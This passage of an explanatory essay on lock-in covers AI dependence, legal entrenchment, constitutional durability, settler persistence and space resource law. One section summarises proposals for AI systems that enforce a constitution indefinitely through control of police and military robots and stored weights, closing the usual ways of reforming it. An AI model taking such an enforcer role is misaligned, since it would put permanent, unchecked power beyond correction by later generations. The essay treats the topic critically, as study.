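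Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Delegating work to AI does not meet this test by itself, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The test is useful because people can check some of the facts it depends on, such as whether an organisation can still work without its AI.

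### What real withdrawals have shown

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July, according to "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", an October 2026 article on the legal site Lawfare. The episode shows that a leading model can become unavailable even when neither its users nor its developer chose to withdraw it.

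The withdrawal is much weaker evidence about whether people could do without AI. Users could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's, so it tested their dependence on two products. Nineteen days is also too short for people to relearn a skill or for a company to rehire staff. A more informative study would compare firms that relied on the two models with similar firms that used competitors' models, and record how much work each completed, how many errors it made and whether anyone went back to working without AI.

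Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose, so part of the recovery may have come from people who had regained access. ChatGPT was also only four months old, so the programmers had hardly had time to forget how to work without it, unlike many people starting work today.

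### What an organisation could track

Ordinary performance measures don't reliably show dependence, because output can rise while people's ability to work without AI falls. Battu suggests testing people on unfamiliar problems without assistance, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. The table combines some of their measures with others based on the cases above.

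| What to track | How to measure it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Results on unfamiliar cases without AI | Falls while ordinary output rises |
| Response to faults | Time taken to diagnose an unfamiliar failure | Lengthens from one drill to the next |
| People who can do the whole job | Number who have done it without AI in the past year | Shrinks, or consists mostly of people near retirement |
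| Exploration | Number of alternatives that staff try or reject | Staff usually accept the first answer |
| Unreviewed decisions | Share of decisions and spending that no person checks | Rises although nobody decided that it should |
| Control over priorities | Time needed to change the system's rules or move to another supplier | Longer than the organisation could survive an outage |

Some of these measures can be combined to estimate the disruption withdrawal would cause. Suppose a hospital reads 200 scans a day with AI, its staff could read 60 a day without it, and retraining would raise that number by 10 each week. If the AI disappeared, the hospital would need 14 weeks to return to 200 a day and would have a backlog of 7,350 scans by then, or about 37 days' work.

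If the staff could still read 120 a day, recovery would take eight weeks and the backlog would reach 2,520. The backlog grows roughly with the square of the missing capacity, so each further loss of skill adds more to it than the one before. A hospital that repeated the calculation every year would learn how quickly withdrawing the system was becoming harder, even if it never found an exact point of no return.

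## Laws and constitutions that later majorities cannot easily change

The law can make a decision hard to reverse by specifying who must agree before anyone may change it. This differs from practical dependence, as when a hospital cannot work without its software but is still legally free to switch it off.

American law generally does not let one legislature bind the next, so a town council that bans bicycles from a park usually cannot stop later councils from repealing the ban. It could, however, replace the park's concrete paths with gravel. Later councils could still vote to let cyclists back in, but they would have to pay for new paths first.

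Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, borrow this example from two other legal scholars to illustrate *entrenchment*, the protection of a rule or policy against later change. The unrepealable ban is *formal* entrenchment, in which a legal rule makes change harder. Other formal methods include requiring a two-thirds vote or forbidding amendment, as Germany's constitution does for its protection of human dignity. The gravel is *functional* entrenchment. An ordinary vote could still reverse the policy, but the policy has made reversal more burdensome or changed who has the power to do it.

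### Ordinary laws that protect themselves

Levinson and Sachs describe three common methods of functional entrenchment:

- **Strengthening allies or weakening opponents.** Older Americans had little political power before Social Security, the public pension programme. The pensions gave them something to defend, and they became a formidable lobby.
- **Changing who belongs to the political community.** Republicans in Congress made Nevada a state in 1864, when it had only about 40,000 people, and gained reliable votes in the Senate.
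- **Moving the decision to another body.** After losing the election of 1800, the Federalists created new federal judgeships and gave them to loyal supporters for life.

In the 1930s, conservative white Democrats ruled the American South, partly because poll taxes and whites-only primary elections kept most Black people and many poor white people from voting. Late in the decade, the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a union federation, began to threaten their rule. Its organisers taught people how to register and paid the poll tax for those who could not afford it. In Huntsville, Alabama, which had about 13,500 people, the CIO paid the tax for 4,000 workers, and the conservative congressman lost his seat.

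Southern politicians responded with labour laws. In 1943, Texas banned unions from making political contributions and from collecting more dues than they reasonably needed, which cut off money for registering voters. Other Southern states copied these rules. In 1947, Southern Democrats in Congress helped pass the Taft–Hartley Act, which banned the *closed shop*, in which an employer hires only union members. Closed shops had been the unions' main source of funds. Without changing the voting rules, these laws made it harder for unions to register the people most likely to vote against the politicians who had passed them.

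The Supreme Court struck down whites-only primaries in 1944, and poll taxes, another formal barrier to voting, were gone by the end of the 1960s, but Taft–Hartley is still in force. Its survival does not prove that the law made its own repeal harder, because employers had their own reasons to support it and many voters dislike compulsory union membership.

These mixed motives help explain why functional entrenchment draws less notice. A clause that forbids repeal has an obvious purpose, but a labour law can entrench a party while also regulating labour. A judge who struck it down as entrenchment might be blocking a policy that voters wanted. No level of union strength is neutral either, because stronger unions help Democrats and weaker ones help Republicans. Any change in labour law can therefore look like entrenchment to one party, and so can a refusal to change it.

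A policy's political effects are also hard to predict. Social Security made its recipients politically active, but Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which gave cash to poor families, seems to have discouraged its recipients from taking part in politics. That left the program exposed to cuts. Some policies become entrenched by accident, as the tax deduction for mortgage interest apparently did when it gave a large group of homeowners and lenders a reason to defend it.

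### The arithmetic of the American amendment rule

Formal entrenchment is easier to measure. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs the support of two-thirds of each house of Congress and then ratification by three-quarters of the states, or 38 of 50, so any 13 states can block it.

In the 2020 census, the 13 smallest states had 14.6 million people between them, or 4.4% of the population of the 50 states. When state legislatures decide on ratification, both chambers normally have to agree, so half the members of one chamber in each of these states could be enough to block an amendment. Those members might represent only about 2.2% of Americans.

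These are the smallest possible shares, and the 13 smallest states are unlikely to act together, since they include both Vermont and Wyoming, which vote for opposite parties. A party-line vote is more realistic. The 13 smallest states that voted for Donald Trump in 2024 hold about 7.5% of the population, and the 13 smallest that voted for Kamala Harris hold about 12.6%. Either group could stop an amendment that the other 37 states supported.

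### Why entrenched law changes in small steps

A high threshold also limits how far a law can move when it does change. *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* (Gilbert, 2017) shows this with a model of seven voters. Suppose they are deciding how strictly to protect animals, and their preferred levels of strictness are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each voter supports whichever proposal is closer to their preference.

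Under majority rule the law settles at 4, because no proposal to move it from there can win four votes. If a change needs five votes, any law between 3 and 5 cannot be changed. A law at 0 could still change, but only with the support of the voter at 3, who would accept only a law closer to 3 than 0 is. The new law must therefore be below 6.

| Votes needed | Laws that cannot change | Furthest a law at 0 could move in one vote |
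|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 4 | Just under 8 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 to 5 | Just under 6 |
| 6 of 7 | 2 to 6 | Just under 4 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 to 7 | Just under 2 |

When values change gradually, an entrenched law can end up neither stable nor in line with what most people want, which Gilbert calls *entrenchment failure*. Suppose the law starts at 4, a change needs five votes, and every voter's preference rises by 0.1 a year. For ten years nothing can change. In the eleventh year, the voter who began at 3 has reached 4.1 and will accept a law just under 4.2, but by then the middle voter wants 5.1. After that, the law can change every year or two, but it stays about one point behind the middle voter for as long as preferences keep rising.

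Entrenched law adapts more easily to a sudden shift. If every voter's preference rose by three points at once, the same five-vote rule would let the law move straight to the new middle position. So entrenched law adapts worst to slow, steady change, which is also the kind people are least likely to notice. Frequent amendments may make the law seem to be keeping up. For example, Texas amended its constitution in 2007, 2011, 2013 and 2015 to extend one property-tax exemption to slightly more disabled veterans and their surviving spouses.

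The model is hard to test, because legislatures seldom vote on proposals they expect to fail. Gilbert's best evidence comes from 37 cases in which American voters faced two conflicting proposals on the same ballot. The proposal closer to existing law won more votes in 24 of them. Chance alone would produce 18 or 19, so this result supports the model only modestly.

The limit also depends on voters deciding one issue at a time. At a constitutional convention, someone who dislikes a large change on one subject can accept it in return for a concession on another. Gilbert's main example is France's Fourth Republic, which argued for four years about reforming its paralysed government and in 1954 made only minor changes. It collapsed in 1958 during a crisis over Algeria, and voters then approved an entire new constitution in a single vote.

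### How long constitutions last

In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied constitutions written since 1789. About half lasted no more than 19 years, and few lasted more than 50. If every constitution had the same chance of ending each year, only about one in 6,000 would last 238 years, as the American one has. Countries have adopted only about a thousand, so some are probably much more durable than others.

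Strict amendment rules do not seem to explain that durability. According to Gilbert, research on constitutional lifespans finds that constitutions that are very easy to amend are short-lived, and so are those that are very hard to amend, because people ignore a rigid constitution instead of updating it.

Replacing a constitution may change less than it appears to, because new constitutions often closely resemble the old ones. Elkins and his colleagues found that amended constitutions cover, on average, 97% of the same topics as before. But a clause that protects slavery covers the same topic as one that abolishes it, so this figure is weak evidence of whether a society's values have lasted.

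American history includes examples of entrenched rules that people replaced, reinterpreted or ignored:

- The country's first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required every state to agree to an amendment. In 1787, a convention called to revise the Articles wrote a new constitution instead, and declared that nine of the thirteen states would be enough to bring it into force.
- In 1896, the Supreme Court ruled that the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of equal protection allowed racial segregation. In 1954, it ruled that the same words forbade segregation in public schools.
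- The Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting in 1870, but Southern states evaded it for most of the next hundred years.

An ordinary law can outlast a constitutional right. Levinson and Sachs cite the law professor Ernest Young, who predicted in 2007 that Social Security's promise of support in old age was less likely to disappear over the next ten years than constitutional rights such as abortion. Both lasted the ten years, but in 2022 the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Social Security continues, though Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote.

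A rule's legal form is a poor guide to how long it will last. James Madison called written limits on power "parchment barriers" and argued that they hold only if people with political power have reasons to defend them. A better guide is who would lose if the rule were repealed, and what they could do to stop it.

### Whether entrenchment is a fault

The main objection is that entrenchment binds people who never agreed to it. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because he calculated that most of the adults who had adopted it would be dead by then. Later generations may also know more than the people who bound them. In March 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. The Civil War began before enough states had ratified it. If they had ratified it and later governments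 had obeyed it, slavery would have been much harder to end by law.

The main defence of entrenchment is that without it a majority can abuse a minority and take away its means of objecting. In 1943, in a case brought by Jehovah's Witnesses, the US Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not force children to salute the flag. It said that a bill of rights places certain subjects "beyond the reach of majorities". Entrenchment can also help a majority keep its own promises. For example, a government that cannot easily refuse to repay its debts can borrow more cheaply.

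The objection that later generations never consented to entrenched rules is too broad if it condemns every inherited constraint, since each generation also inherits debts, wars and buildings it did not choose. People's ability to discover that an inherited rule is wrong and change it matters more than whether they consented to it. The case for entrenchment is therefore strongest for rules that protect this ability, such as free speech, regular elections and an equal right to vote.

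But even procedural rules can favour one side. Each US state has two senators, although California has nearly seventy times as many people as Wyoming, and under the Constitution no state can lose its equal representation without its consent. Levinson and Sachs doubt that Americans would choose this arrangement if starting again.

### Constitutions that AI systems enforce

So far, every constitution has depended on people to interpret and enforce it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), the report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. By AGI the report means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill summarises how a dominant government could use it to preserve a constitution indefinitely:

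1. The government trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AI the power to enforce the constitution, for example by building every police and military robot to obey it.
3. It stores copies of the AI's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the AI behaves, in many places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions, which have gone on learning, still have the same goals.

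MacAskill compares the last step to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. Two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

The Forethought report adds that several copies could judge each question separately and take a majority vote. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of error, a majority of three would be wrong about once in 3,400 decisions, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million. But this protects only against random errors. If the original misunderstood the constitution, every copy would probably do so in the same way.

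An AI enforcer could close most of the usual ways out of an entrenched constitution.

| Way out | Past example | How AI could close it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the constitution | The convention of 1787 | The AI controls the police and army, so rebels cannot win them over |
| Reinterpret it | The segregation rulings of 1896 and 1954 | The stored original decides what the words mean |
| Ignore it | Southern states and the Fifteenth Amendment | Enforcement no longer depends on willing local officials |
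| Wait for the rulers to die | China's reforms after Mao's death in 1976 | The AI does not age, and copies replace any that are destroyed |
| Rely on foreign intervention | The defeat of Nazi Germany in 1945 | AI helps one power dominate the world, or makes defence much easier than attack |

Death may limit dictators' rule less than people assume. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, cited in the Forethought report, suggests that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

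Losing the ability to reinterpret a constitution could matter a great deal. The Congress that proposed the Fourteenth Amendment also allowed segregated schools in Washington, DC. An AI that preserved that Congress's views might have ruled in Brown v. Board of Education (1954) that school segregation could continue. Words such as "equal protection" let later judges apply a principle more consistently than the people who wrote it did, and a perfect record of what those people thought could prevent that.

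An AI-enforced constitution could still allow amendments. The Forethought report suggests that an institution could resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An AI could then protect democratic elections as reliably as it could protect a dictatorship. The danger therefore depends largely on what the AI's makers tell it to preserve and whether they leave later generations a way to change those instructions.

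Several premises of the proposal are uncertain. Nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. According to the Forethought report, people could probably solve this problem with enough time and effort, partly because the enforcer would need only human-level ability. The AI's values might also change as it learned about a changing world. Resetting it often would reduce this risk but not remove it, because after each reset it would still have to learn about new situations before it could judge them.

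If an argument kept leading the copies to disagree, the institution could forbid the AI systems to consider it, or even stop philosophical progress altogether. The report's most confident claim is that a society could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating. Stagnation would preserve the founders' values by preventing thinking that might reveal their mistakes.

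The proposal also assumes that one power, or a group acting together, could defend the institution against everyone else. It shows at most that such a system is feasible, and the report says much less about whether anyone would choose to build one. A government might also create such a system gradually, through what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, with no single decision for opponents to resist.

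Today's constitutions for AI systems, by contrast, are very easy to change. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, points out that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the constitution for its model Claude, and can rewrite it whenever it likes. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an essay by the political economist Andy Hall, distinguishes human dictators who use AI from an AI that is itself the dictator, but treats both as problems of unchecked power. An AI-enforced constitution could also give one group unchecked power if that group could secretly replace the stored original. The group could then amend the constitution at will, while nobody else could change it.

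### Signs that a policy is becoming hard to repeal

To tell whether a policy is entrenched or just popular, an observer has to compare its survival with its public support. Suppose a law passed with the support of 52% of the public. If an attempt to repeal it fails when 48% of the public supports repeal, the law's popularity explains the result. But if attempts keep failing when 65% support repeal, something other than popularity is probably protecting the law.

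One failed repeal is weak evidence that a law has become unusually hard to change, because popular changes often fail in the United States. Levinson and Sachs cite an estimate by the political scientist Martin Gilens that a change supported by three-quarters of Americans has only a 39% chance of becoming law. Other signs can appear before anyone attempts a repeal.

| Sign | What to measure |
|---|---|
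| The people who benefit become organised | Their membership of lobby groups and turnout at elections, compared with those of people who bear the cost |
| Opponents lose the means to oppose | Their funds, members and registered voters before and after the policy |
| The electorate changes | Whether opponents are leaving, or supporters are arriving or gaining the vote |
| The decision moves elsewhere | How many bodies must agree to a repeal, and how soon voters could replace their members |
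| Repeal disappears from politics | Whether parties that still oppose the policy have stopped proposing to end it |
| Amendments fail to close the gap | The distance between the law and middle opinion after each change |
| Enforcement stops needing people | How much of it would continue if officials refused to take part |

In 2011, Wisconsin's Republican legislature passed a labour law that restricted collective bargaining by public employees and stopped their unions from collecting dues through the payroll, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. By 2013, the share of the state's public employees represented by unions had fallen from 53.4% to 37.6%, which left the law's main opponents with less money and fewer members to campaign for its repeal.

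## First settlers, new territories and space colonies

The founders of a new society can write its laws themselves, without having to amend old ones or persuade existing members as reformers of an old society must. People who arrive later have to deal with what the founders set up. If a small group's values can last for centuries, the effect should be easiest to see in a new settlement.

In 1973 the American geographer Wilbur Zelinsky proposed the *doctrine of first effective settlement*, which Saint-Andre quotes in *The Anglosphere in America*. It holds that when people settle an empty territory or drive out its inhabitants, the first group to build a self-sustaining society there has a crucial influence on the area's later culture, "no matter how tiny the initial band of settlers may have been". Zelinsky thought that a few dozen early colonists could matter more than tens of thousands of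 immigrants a few generations later.

The first settlers set up the churches, schools, courts and markets. A family that arrives thirty years later needs work, neighbours and somewhere to send its children, and fitting in is easier than setting up institutions of its own. Those children grow up in the founders' institutions, and each family that adapts gives the next more reason to do the same.

The word "effective" makes the doctrine hard to test. Zelinsky ignored colonies that failed, such as Walter Raleigh's in North Carolina, but nobody at the time could have known which colonies would fail. A group counts as the founders only if its society lasted, so the claim that founders have a lasting influence is partly true by definition. A fair test has to compare people who arrived before a place's institutions formed with similar people who arrived afterward.

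### Women's work in American counties

Haddad (2023), in *Settlers and Norms*, makes this comparison using American counties created between 1840 and 1940. Legislatures formed some of them on land that had never belonged to a county, though Native Americans had often lived there until settlers and the government drove them out. Legislatures formed others from parts of existing counties, where settlers already had churches, schools and local customs.

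Haddad treats everyone recorded in the first census after a county's creation as its settlers. She could not ask them what they thought about women working, so she inferred their views from the customs of their birthplaces. For immigrants, she looked at whether women's employment in their home country was above the median, and for Americans born in another state, whether that state had given women rights over their property and earnings.

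In counties formed on unorganised land, each extra percentage point in the share of foreign-born settlers from high-employment countries was associated with about 0.07 percentage points more women in the labour force at the first census and about 0.02 points more a century later. In counties carved from older ones, she found no relationship at either date.

The estimates imply that a 50-point difference in this share between two new counties went with a 3.5-point gap in women's employment at the start, when about 11% of women in these counties worked, and a one-point gap a century later. In surveys from the 1990s, people in counties that had received more of these settlers were also about 28% more likely to think that husbands and wives should both contribute to household income.

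Comparing the two kinds of county tests Zelinsky's explanation against simpler ones. If immigrants changed a place just by bringing their habits, they should have changed the older counties too. If something about the region or the period had raised women's employment, it should have done so in both kinds of county. Haddad also accounts for region and period by comparing counties created in the same state and decade. When she repeated the analysis for people living in the new counties 10, 20 and up to 80 years after their creation, the origins of these later residents did not predict women's employment.

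But settlers chose where to live, and those who expected women to work may have chosen places with jobs for women. Haddad tried to address this problem by using European weather, since bad seasons pushed people to emigrate regardless of conditions in America. This method gave a result in the same direction, but its long-run estimate was more than twice as large. She suggests that like-minded people may have kept moving to the same counties, and she found that immigrants tended to go where people from their own country had settled by 1850.

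If the founders' values last because similar people keep joining them, the effect may fade when such people stop arriving. That would make it easier to reverse than Zelinsky's account implies. But if newcomers adapt to the founders' institutions, a change in who arrives will make little difference.

Part of the early result is automatic, because a settler who works is herself counted in the county's employment rate. Also, finding no effect in the older counties does not show that there was none, unless the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one in the new counties.

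Conditions at the founding might also matter more than the founders' origins. The historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued in 1893 that life on the frontier had made Americans individualistic. In 2020 the economists Samuel Bazzi, Martin Fiszbein and Mesay Gebresilasse tested this by measuring how long each county had spent near the edge of settlement between 1790 and 1890. Counties that spent longer on the frontier are more individualistic and more opposed to redistribution today. The kind of people who went there probably contributed, since a hard and lonely life attracts some people more than others. Haddad reports that her result holds after accounting for time on the frontier, so both influences may be real.

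### When neighbours repeat the same coincidence

Economists have published many studies that trace modern attitudes to events centuries ago, and most of them share a statistical problem. Suppose that Scandinavians mostly settled the north of a region, and that northern farms employed more women for an unrelated reason. Data from a hundred northern counties would then seem to confirm that Scandinavian values raised women's employment, although all the counties would reflect the same coincidence. A test that treats them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence will greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

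Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how serious this can be. They simulated maps of 250 imaginary towns and gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" value. Neighbouring towns had similar values, but the two sets of values were unrelated. An ordinary test found a significant link in 38% of these maps, when it should have found one in about 5%.

Conley and Kelly re-examined 30 studies from leading journals. Simple controls for geography, such as latitude and longitude, made the reported effect of history statistically insignificant in 11 of them. After a fuller correction, the results in only two of the 30 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two. Conley and Kelly stress that history may still matter as much as the original studies claim, but the data are too imprecise to tell.

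Morgan Kelly had reached a similar conclusion in 2019 from 27 studies. When he replaced the historical variable with random values that were similar in neighbouring places, the random values often fitted the modern data better. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly applied basic checks to 25 studies, and the effects typically shrank by more than half.

A more sympathetic review, *Persistence*, reran most of the analyses from seven well-known studies. The table gives the size of each link, ignoring its direction, in standard deviations of the modern outcome per standard deviation of the historical cause. The causal estimates come from natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the modern outcome, such as distance from the coast, affected the strength of the historical cause.

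| Historical cause and modern outcome | Correlation | Causal estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade and African incomes | 0.49 | 0.36, not significant | Few observations; earlier prosperity may explain the link |
| Slave trade and mistrust in Africa | 0.19 | 0.10 | Depends on respondents from Benin, Ghana and Nigeria |
| Ploughs and women's employment | 0.32 | 0.78, not significant | Fails a correction for testing several outcomes |
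| The medieval Church and individualism | 0.49 | None | No natural experiment |
| Medieval pogroms and antisemitic violence between the wars | 0.11 | None | Only one outcome held up |
| Medieval ports and peace between Hindus and Muslims | 0.17 | 0.16, not significant | Data not public |
| Self-governing medieval towns and civic spirit in Italy | 0.37 | 0.11 | Only one outcome held up |

The correlations average about 0.28 and the causal estimates about 0.11. The reviewer calls this pooling naive and chose the results that had best survived the review's own checks, so both averages are probably too high. Two of the five causal estimates, on mistrust in Africa and on Italian towns, carry about 99% of the weight in the causal average because more precise estimates count for more. The Italian estimate's outcome is whether a town received a medal for resisting the fascists, which the reviewer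 substituted after the original outcomes had failed.

Haddad's study may have the same problem. Her main tests group neighbouring counties into small squares, and Conley and Kelly find that small groups usually make results look more certain than they are. More reassuringly, she reports that her findings hold when she allows for links between counties up to 1,000 kilometres apart. A harder test would replace her data on settlers' origins with random geographical patterns, as Conley and Kelly do.

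### How much a founding settles

Even if these averages are right, the effects are far from what most people would call irreversible. In a simple comparison, an effect of 0.28 means that history accounts for about 8% of the variation between places, and 0.11 means about 1%. If two places' histories differ by one standard deviation, the place whose history favours a higher outcome would have one about 58% of the time with the larger effect and 53% with the smaller. By comparison, the first draw from the urn removed a third of the uncertainty about its final colours.

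Haddad's settlers did not stop values from changing either. The share of American women in the labour force rose from about a fifth in 1900 to about three-fifths in 2000. A gap of one percentage point between counties is tiny compared with that rise. If the settlers' influence has faded at a steady rate, it has halved about every 55 years.

We do not know whether such effects usually fade. *Persistence* found no clear relationship between the size of an effect and how long it had lasted among the seven studies, but seven is too few to reveal one. The study of German pogroms linked violence around 1349 to violence in the 1920s but, oddly, found only a weak link to the anti-Jewish riots of the early nineteenth century. The proposed explanation is that hatred survived unseen and surfaced when conditions allowed. The reviewer is unpersuaded, but if the explanation is right, people's behaviour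 in quiet times does not reliably show which values have survived.

These studies could also miss the strongest kind of lock-in, because they compare places with one another and so cannot detect anything that all the places share. Tens of millions of immigrants came to the United States speaking other languages, and most of their grandchildren grew up speaking English. That is probably the clearest success of Zelinsky's doctrine, but comparing women's employment, or anything else, between English-speaking counties would never reveal it. The small average effects therefore apply only to differences within a society, and a founding could still have a large effect on what the whole society has in common.

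### Dividing up the stars

The American counties stayed open to change because people moved between them and they all answered to the same federal government. Colonies around other stars might have neither migration between them nor a shared government. In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill argues that the first division of the stars could last indefinitely.

His argument depends on *defence dominance*, meaning that territory is much easier to hold than to take. If this were true of star systems, and remained true once people had invented nearly everything they ever would, the first owners could keep their systems for as long as they wished. They might sell or give some away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

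The rule for the first division would then matter a great deal. A rule of "finders keepers" would favour whoever was most powerful when travel to the stars became possible, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. A more principled procedure could still go wrong if its principle were mistaken. The officials who chose the rule might only want to prevent disputes over the next few launches, without meaning to decide who would hold power in a million years.

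MacAskill thinks this moment could come surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up research, because the energy needed is small compared with what the sun produces. He relies on *Eternity in six hours* (2013), in which Armstrong and Sandberg work out how a civilisation could send machines to every reachable galaxy. Automated factories would take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors. Each new collector would power faster mining, so the whole job would take about 31 years.

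The swarm would then launch small machines that could build copies of themselves on arrival. In the version that needs the most energy, two fusion-powered probes would fly to each of about 760 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm captures a third of the sun's output and that the launchers are 50% efficient. Sending all the probes would then take six hours.

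The six-hour figure depends on each self-copying machine weighing only 30 grams. Armstrong and Sandberg find this reasonable because a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree. If the machine weighed a kilogram, the launches would take about eight days. If it weighed 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, they would take 11,400 years. Even that is short compared with the age of the stars, so lack of energy probably would not prevent expansion. It is much less certain that anyone can build a machine that lands on an asteroid and creates an industrial base from the rock.

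Interstellar travel that takes few resources might make a star system easier to attack, and does not make it easy to defend. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a five-kilogram probe at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 650 megatons of TNT, roughly thirteen times the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Defenders ten light years away would see the launch only about 37 days before the probe arrived.

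But defenders would also have methods that need few resources. At that speed, a speck of dust weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram could destroy an unshielded probe, so a cloud of dust might protect a planet. An attacker who can wreck a system may not be able to take it over. Nobody knows which side would have the advantage. MacAskill himself notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways round them.

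His argument applies to values only if the first owners can also keep their colonies' values from changing, for example by living indefinitely or by building AI systems to preserve their principles. Otherwise, secure borders would settle who owns a star system, but the owners could still change their minds, and their descendants could disagree with them. Isolated colonies might even grow more varied, as separated languages do. Defence dominance also has an advantage, since it would prevent a single regime from conquering everyone else.

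A contest over resources could become decisive within our own solar system. The sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, points out that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could use this energy to outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. Rules about asteroids and the Moon may therefore matter long before anyone can reach another star.

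### How practice could decide who owns the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from appropriating any part of outer space, including the Moon, by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. It does not mention who owns ice or metal that a company has dug up. Forethought notes that it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty.

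Some countries have answered the question in their own laws. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell resources that they extract in space, while denying that this was a claim to territory. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed similar laws over the next six years. Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The comparison is weaker for a small deposit of ice because the ice, unlike fish, does not replenish itself, and a company that removes all of it has taken everything that made the site worth having.

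The Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles that the United States launched in 2020, contain the same position on mining. More than fifty countries had signed by the summer of 2025, though China and Russia had not. The signatories agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They also agree to announce *safety zones* around their operations, so that others can coordinate with them and avoid causing damage. Each zone is supposed to match the size of the operation and end when the operation does.

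A safety zone is sensible because a landing rocket can throw dust and stones at distant equipment, but it could also give its owner most of the benefits of property. In 2016 the astronomer Martin Elvis and two colleagues described how this could happen on the few lunar peaks in almost constant sunlight, which together cover about one square kilometre. Whoever put a delicate solar telescope on one could ask everyone else to stay away. They would control the peak for as long as the telescope worked, without claiming to own it.

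In August 2025 NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, ordered faster work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon, partly because the first country to install one could declare a "keep-out zone" around it. China and Russia also plan to build a lunar reactor. If each side hurries because it expects the other to claim the best sites, both may end up defending keep-out zones even though neither would have wanted a general rule allowing them.

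Repeated behaviour can also change what a treaty means. Under international law, later practice counts in interpreting a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on its meaning. In 2020 NASA offered a company, Lunar Outpost, one dollar to collect a small sample of lunar soil and leave it on the Moon. The soil was worth little to NASA, but the contract treated a private company as able to sell it. If many such sales follow and few governments object, a court or a conference may later find that practice has already settled whether companies can sell lunar soil.

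Similarly, one government's claim to seabed resources became a general rule within thirteen years. In 1945 President Truman declared that the United States controlled the resources of the continental shelf off its coasts. Other countries made their own claims, and in 1958 an international convention recognised coastal states' rights over the shelf.

Countries can also agree to put off deciding who owns a territory, as they did with Antarctica. Seven countries had claimed parts of it by the 1950s, and some of the claims overlapped. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 neither accepted nor rejected these claims, but it barred new ones. The treaty still holds, perhaps because mining there has never been worth the cost. The Moon is in much the same position today, since nobody has begun to mine it commercially.

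An attempt to set a stricter rule for the Moon has largely failed. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind, but no country that has launched its own astronauts has ratified it. A United Nations working group is now drafting principles on space resources, under a plan that runs until 2027. The principles will be recommendations even if governments adopt them, and countries with mining laws may keep following their own.

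For now, reversing course would be easy, because no town or industry depends on a lunar claim. It will become harder once companies have borrowed money against a site and built equipment there that they cannot move. Forethought therefore suggests agreeing now on limits that take effect later, for instance when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. It also recommends rules that expire unless governments renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network, began with temporary agreements in the 1960s, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Permanent agreements replaced them about nine years later.

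It also proposes that any new space law or treaty include a clause making travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance, since hardly anyone has plans it would disrupt. The same lack of plans makes it hard to get governments to discuss the subject, because they presumably consider rapid expansion into space very unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years.

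## Languages, skills and ways of life that die out

When settlers set up their own schools, courts and markets, the people already living there often start using them too. They may stop passing on their language, their crafts and eventually their idea of a good life. Many of these losses are complete, and people have tried to reverse some of them, so they provide evidence of how permanent such changes are.

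Languages are the best-studied case. Domari, a language of the Middle East, has more than a quarter of a million speakers but is endangered because too few children are learning it. Neko and Mato, in Papua New Guinea, have only hundreds of speakers each but are not endangered, because children are still learning them.

### When parents stop passing on a language

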